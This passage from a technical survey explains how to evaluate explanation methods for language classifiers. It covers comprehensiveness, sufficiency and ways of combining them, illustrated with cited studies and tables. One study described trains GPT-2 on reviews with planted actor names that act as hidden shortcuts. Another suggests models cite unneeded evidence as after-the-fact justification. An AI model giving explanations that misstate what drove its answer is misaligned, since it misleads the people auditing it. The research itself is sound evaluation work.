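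If #1 marks a positive review and the rest of the review is also positive, deleting #1 may hardly change the prediction, because the other words still support it. Comprehensiveness would then be low even though the explanation is correct. The evaluator should therefore use texts in which the planted token contradicts the other words, or report results separately for texts where it contradicts them and texts where it agrees.

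Artificial tokens that always determine the class are an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews instead, and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. The "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and the "bad" actor only in negative ones. With the names in 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the "bad" actor lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "good" actor lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the opposite class's actor.

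Eshuijs and colleagues then tested how well attribution scores separated the planted name from random names. LIME and their own method, which traces the contributions of individual attention components, did better than Integrated Gradients. Their method has an advantage in this test because they designed it after studying how the same model processed the planted names.

They did not test erasure metrics either, but varying how often the names appear produces models that rely on them to different, measurable degrees. A model's reliance is measured by how much accuracy it loses when a planted name replaces the original one, a swap that leaves the sentence ordinary rather than damaged. An evaluator can then delete the name from each model's input and check whether comprehensiveness is higher for the models that lose more accuracy. If it isn't, the metric or its removal operation is unsuitable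 for comparing those models.

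## Combining scores and reporting them

Measuring both comprehensiveness and sufficiency gives each explanation method two scores, but ranking the methods requires one. Researchers combine the two scores using several formulas, which don't always rank the same method first.

Let c be comprehensiveness and s sufficiency, where a lower s is better. Suppose method X has c = 0.50 and s = 0.30, and method Y has c = 0.30 and s = 0.10.

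| Composite | Formula | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | c + (1 − s) | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Difference | c − s | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Harmonic mean | 2c(1 − s) / (c + 1 − s) | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Average rank | (rank on c + rank on s) / 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

### Sums and differences

The sum is always the difference plus one, so the two formulas rank methods identically. In both, a gain on one metric cancels an equal loss on the other. X and Y therefore tie, although removing X's rationale lowers the probability by 0.20 more than removing Y's does, and the probability is 0.20 higher with Y's rationale alone than with X's alone.

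In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) use the difference to evaluate a method that trains a classifier together with a component that selects rationales. They trained several versions on film reviews and tested them on Stormfront, a hate-speech dataset. Two versions had almost the same difference, 0.052 and 0.049. The first had a comprehensiveness of 0.167 and a sufficiency of 0.115, and the second had 0.110 and 0.062. Their harmonic means were further apart, at 0.28 and 0.20.

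A sum also depends more on whichever score varies more between methods. In Huang and Chan's original soft scores for film reviews, Soft-NS had a range nearly twelve times as wide as Soft-NC. Adding the two, as Ghasemi Madani and colleagues do, would therefore rank those methods almost entirely by sufficiency. The main results for Noiser give only the combined score, so readers can't tell which metric produced its lead.

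### The harmonic mean

*GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explanations of neural networks that process graphs, introduced a weighted harmonic mean called the characterization score:

C = (w₊ + w₋) / [w₊ / Fid₊ + w₋ / (1 − Fid₋)]

Fid₊ is the share of predictions that change after the evaluator removes the explanation, and Fid₋ is the share that change when only the explanation remains. They correspond to c and s, but use changes in predicted class instead of drops in probability. Equal weights give the formula in the table above. Y beats X only if comprehensiveness gets less than about 19% of the weight.

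*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) still uses this score, but describes Fid₊ inconsistently, both as the effect of removing the important parts and as how well those parts preserve the prediction. Only the first description fits the formula. Swapping the two fidelity scores would reward bad explanations.

The harmonic mean is low whenever either of its inputs is low. X does better than Y because 0.50 and 0.70 are closer together than 0.30 and 0.90. However, whether two scores look balanced depends on their scale. If X and Y explain the same input, dividing c and s by its null difference N can change the winner:

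| N | X: c/N and 1 − s/N | Y: c/N and 1 − s/N | Harmonic mean, X | Harmonic mean, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.625 and 0.625 | 0.375 and 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.525 |
| 0.60 | 0.833 and 0.500 | 0.500 and 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 and 0.400 | 0.600 and 0.800 | 0.571 | 0.686 |

The harmonic mean also gives redundant evidence a low score. In the film-review example at the start, the word "superb" had a comprehensiveness of 0.07 and a sufficiency of 0.04. Its harmonic mean is only 0.13, although the word alone is almost enough to produce the prediction.

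When the metrics count how often the predicted class changes, each explanation passes or fails each test. Evaluators usually combine the pass rates for the whole dataset. Two pass rates of 0.50 give a harmonic mean of 0.50 whether half the explanations pass both tests or every explanation passes exactly one. Reporting the share that pass both would distinguish these cases.

### The area between two curves

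For attributions, the evaluator can remove tokens once with the most important first and once with the least important first, then measure the area between the two curves. Brioso and colleagues write it as

ABPC = (1/K) × Σ [f_least(k) − f_most(k)], summed over k = 1, …, K

Here f_least(k) and f_most(k) are the model's outputs after removing the k lowest-ranked and the k highest-ranked tokens, respectively. A large area means that the output stays high when low-ranked tokens are removed but falls when high-ranked ones are.

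On the full grid, sufficiency equals the AOPC of the reversed ranking, so this is again the difference c − s, but on ERASER's grid the two calculations differ.

The area doesn't show which curve produced it. In the earlier OR/AND model, the ranking with the best sufficiency and the worst comprehensiveness scored 0.50 on both, and the ranking with the opposite strengths scored 0.75 on both. Both rankings have an area of zero, as does a random order on average. Plotting both curves together with a random one avoids this problem.

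### Average ranks

An evaluator with many metrics can rank the methods on each one and average the ranks. Klein and colleagues prefer this to averaging scores because metrics have different units, some have no upper limit, and a few extreme values can dominate a mean. But averaging ranks treats a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.30.

A method's average rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. In the earlier example with four methods, A had a comprehensiveness of 0.42 and a sufficiency of 0.20, and B had 0.38 and 0.08. The table shows their average ranks in different comparisons, with their own scores unchanged. E is a new method with a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.25.

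| Methods | Metrics | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | 2.00 | **1.50** |
| A, B, C, D | The same two and the share of tokens to change the class | **1.67** | 2.33 |
| A, B, D | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| A, B, D, E | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | **1.50** | 2.00 |

E falls between A and B on comprehensiveness, which pushes B down a place, but it is behind both of them on sufficiency.

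Rescaling each metric between the worst and best method has the same weakness. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues do this in their Normalized Relative Gain:

gain = (score − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

For sufficiency, the worst score is the highest one. With only X and Y, both average 0.50. Adding a third method that is worse than both on both metrics can put either one ahead, depending on its scores. If the third method has c = 0.10 and s = 0.32, Y leads X by 0.75 to 0.55. If it has c = 0.28 and s = 0.60, X leads Y by 0.80 to 0.55.

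The overall score in UNIREX combines faithfulness with agreement with human annotations and the classifier's accuracy. One version of UNIREX, trained to match the annotations but not to be faithful, scored lowest on the faithfulness component among the methods that used annotations, but still beat all the older methods on the overall score.

Near-duplicate metrics cause a further problem, because each copy adds another vote for the same property. The three metrics that gave identical rankings on 3D volumes in the benchmark by Klein and colleagues all put LRP Attention first and DeepLIFT thirteenth. Recalculating the averages from the published ranks shows how much this matters:

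| Method | All 11 metrics (place) | Identical metrics counted once (place) | Identical metrics left out (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGrad | 5.8 (1) | 5.8 (1) | 5.8 (3) |
| LRP Attention | 6.2 (2) | 7.3 (5) | 8.1 (9) |
| Guided Backpropagation | 6.7 (3) | 6.7 (4) | 6.6 (4) |
| Expected Gradients | 7.0 (4) | 6.1 (3) | 5.5 (2) |
| DeepLIFT | 7.2 (5) | 5.9 (2) | 5.0 (1) |

Less obvious duplicates, such as comprehensiveness measured by both deletion and masking, have the same effect to a lesser degree. An evaluator can group the metrics by the claim they test, average the ranks within each group, and then average the groups. Klein and colleagues also publish the median and standard deviation of each method's ranks. LRP Attention's median rank was 3, but its ranks ranged from 1 to 16.

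### When the two scores move in opposite directions

In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model cites different evidence when it explains its answer in English instead of the language of the input. Companies often want English explanations because their analysts work in English. The researchers translated examples from e-SNLI, FEVER and the hate-speech dataset HateXplain into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B then predicted a label, copied one to three short pieces of evidence from the input without translating them, and wrote an explanation in either the input language or English.

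In this study, comprehensiveness is the share of texts whose label changes when the evidence is masked, and sufficiency is the share whose label stays the same when only the evidence remains. Higher is better for both. Switching to English explanations lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. The drop in comprehensiveness was statistically significant in 19. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.01.

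The composites don't show this consistent pattern. The table gives each score with explanations in the input language, followed by the score with English ones:

| Task, input language, model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Hindi, Qwen | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.253 → 0.387 | 0.97 → 0.85 | 0.37 → 0.42 |
| e-SNLI, Chinese, Qwen | 0.577 → 0.507 | 0.341 → 0.409 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.43 → 0.45 |
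| FEVER, Chinese, Qwen | 0.931 → 0.500 | 0.124 → 0.389 | 1.06 → 0.89 | 0.22 → 0.44 |
| FEVER, Hindi, Qwen | 0.579 → 0.101 | 0.334 → 0.612 | 0.91 → 0.71 | 0.42 → 0.17 |
| FEVER, Chinese, Llama | 0.170 → 0.138 | 0.712 → 0.749 | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.27 → 0.23 |

The sum falls in 15 of the 24 combinations, rises in eight and stays the same in one. The harmonic mean rises in 16 and falls in eight. An evaluator who published only the harmonic mean would conclude that English explanations usually come with better evidence, while one who published only the sum would conclude that they usually come with worse evidence.

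Banerjee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shift towards evidence that neatly justifies the label but that the model doesn't need. In one Hindi example, the model was asked whether "It was raining, so she took an umbrella and left the house" implies that she used an umbrella because of the rain. When it explained its answer in Hindi, it cited both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changed the label. In English it cited only the rain, and masking that didn't change the label.

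The prompt's wording is unlikely to be the cause. Five rewordings changed the Hindi comprehensiveness on e-SNLI by only about 0.03, while the gap between the two explanation languages was 0.258. The amount of evidence can't easily explain the pattern either, because selecting more text usually improves both scores. But the scores don't prove Banerjee and colleagues' suggestion that the model is inventing a justification after the fact, because redundant evidence also has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, even when the model uses it.

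A sum below 1 means that the text without the evidence preserves the label more often than the evidence alone does. The sum was below 1 in 47 of the 48 results for inputs in the four languages. The remaining text is usually longer than the evidence, so comparing the evidence with random pieces of the same length would help show whether the model chose its evidence well.

### When to combine

A composite is useful when a program has to choose between many candidates automatically and the intended use requires both properties. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues trained one version of UNIREX on a comprehensiveness objective, one on a sufficiency objective and one on both:

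| Training objective | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness only | 0.350 | 0.310 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.166 | 0.152 |
| Both | 0.302 | 0.113 |

Training on both gave the best sufficiency and reduced comprehensiveness only slightly. In such cases, the evaluator should fix the formula and weights before seeing any results. Averaging is also reasonable for metrics that test the same claim, such as comprehensiveness under two removal operations, if they rank the methods similarly.

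The scores should stay separate when the explanation's use depends on only one of them. Shanklin and colleagues mention a developer who uses an explanation to find and correct a model's reliance on a misleading feature. This developer needs to know what the prediction depends on, so good sufficiency can't make up for poor comprehensiveness. They argue that the use of an explanation has to justify the choice of metric, and this argument also applies to the weights in a composite, including equal weights.

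Even when a composite is appropriate, reporting both component scores with it takes no extra work and lets readers apply their own weights. If two reasonable composites produce different winners, the result depends on the formula, and neither composite should settle the comparison.

### A worked report

Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution results are meaningful only relative to assumptions, such as what replaces a missing feature, and that researchers should report these assumptions. The same applies to selected passages. In an invented example, a language model answers 200 questions, each with twelve passages, and names the three passages it relied on for each answer. The evaluator compares each list with the three passages that received the most attention inside the model.

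| Item | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|
| Output | Probability of the model's original answer, whether or not it is correct |
| Removal operation | Deletion, with the other passages keeping their numbers; repeated with unrelated passages as replacements |
| Length | Three passages for both methods, 285 to 315 tokens in total; no removal grid, because the model's lists are unordered |
| Full input | Average probability 0.82 |
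| Empty input | The question without passages, average probability 0.34 |
| Null difference | Average 0.48; below 0.05 for 31 questions |
| Random selections | All 220 possible sets of three passages for each question |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals from resampling the questions |

The removal operation needs a second version because keeping only the selected text can produce inputs unlike the training data, as *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* notes. The length entry follows the principle in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* of giving every method the same amount of text on each input. Scoring all 220 sets takes 440 runs per question, including those for both methods.

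| Result | Model's list | Most attention | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, higher is better | 0.30 (0.26 to 0.34) | 0.36 (0.32 to 0.40) | Average 0.08; best 5% at least 0.32 |
| Sufficiency, lower is better | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.08) | 0.14 (0.11 to 0.17) | Average 0.34; best 5% at most 0.06 |
| Median percentile, comprehensiveness | 92 | 96 | 50 |
| Median percentile, sufficiency | 95 | 88 | 50 |
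| Comprehensiveness as a share of the null difference | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Share of the null difference preserved by the selection alone | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The last two rows are ratios of means, so the 31 questions with very small null differences don't distort them.

Both methods clearly beat random selections, but the two metrics rank them in opposite orders. Attention leads by 0.06 on comprehensiveness (0.03 to 0.09), and the model's list leads by 0.08 on sufficiency (0.05 to 0.11). Both leads remain when unrelated passages replace the removed ones. On individual questions, the same method scores better on both metrics in 118 cases, and each method scores better on one metric in 58. In the other 24, both methods selected the same passages.

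A composite score would hide this reversal, and the winner would depend on the formula. The model's list scores higher on the difference c − s (0.24 to 0.22), while attention scores higher on the harmonic mean (0.51 to 0.45). The evaluator therefore reports no overall winner. The model's list is better for a reader who wants three passages that support the answer by themselves, and attention is better for an auditor looking for the passages whose removal would most weaken the answer.
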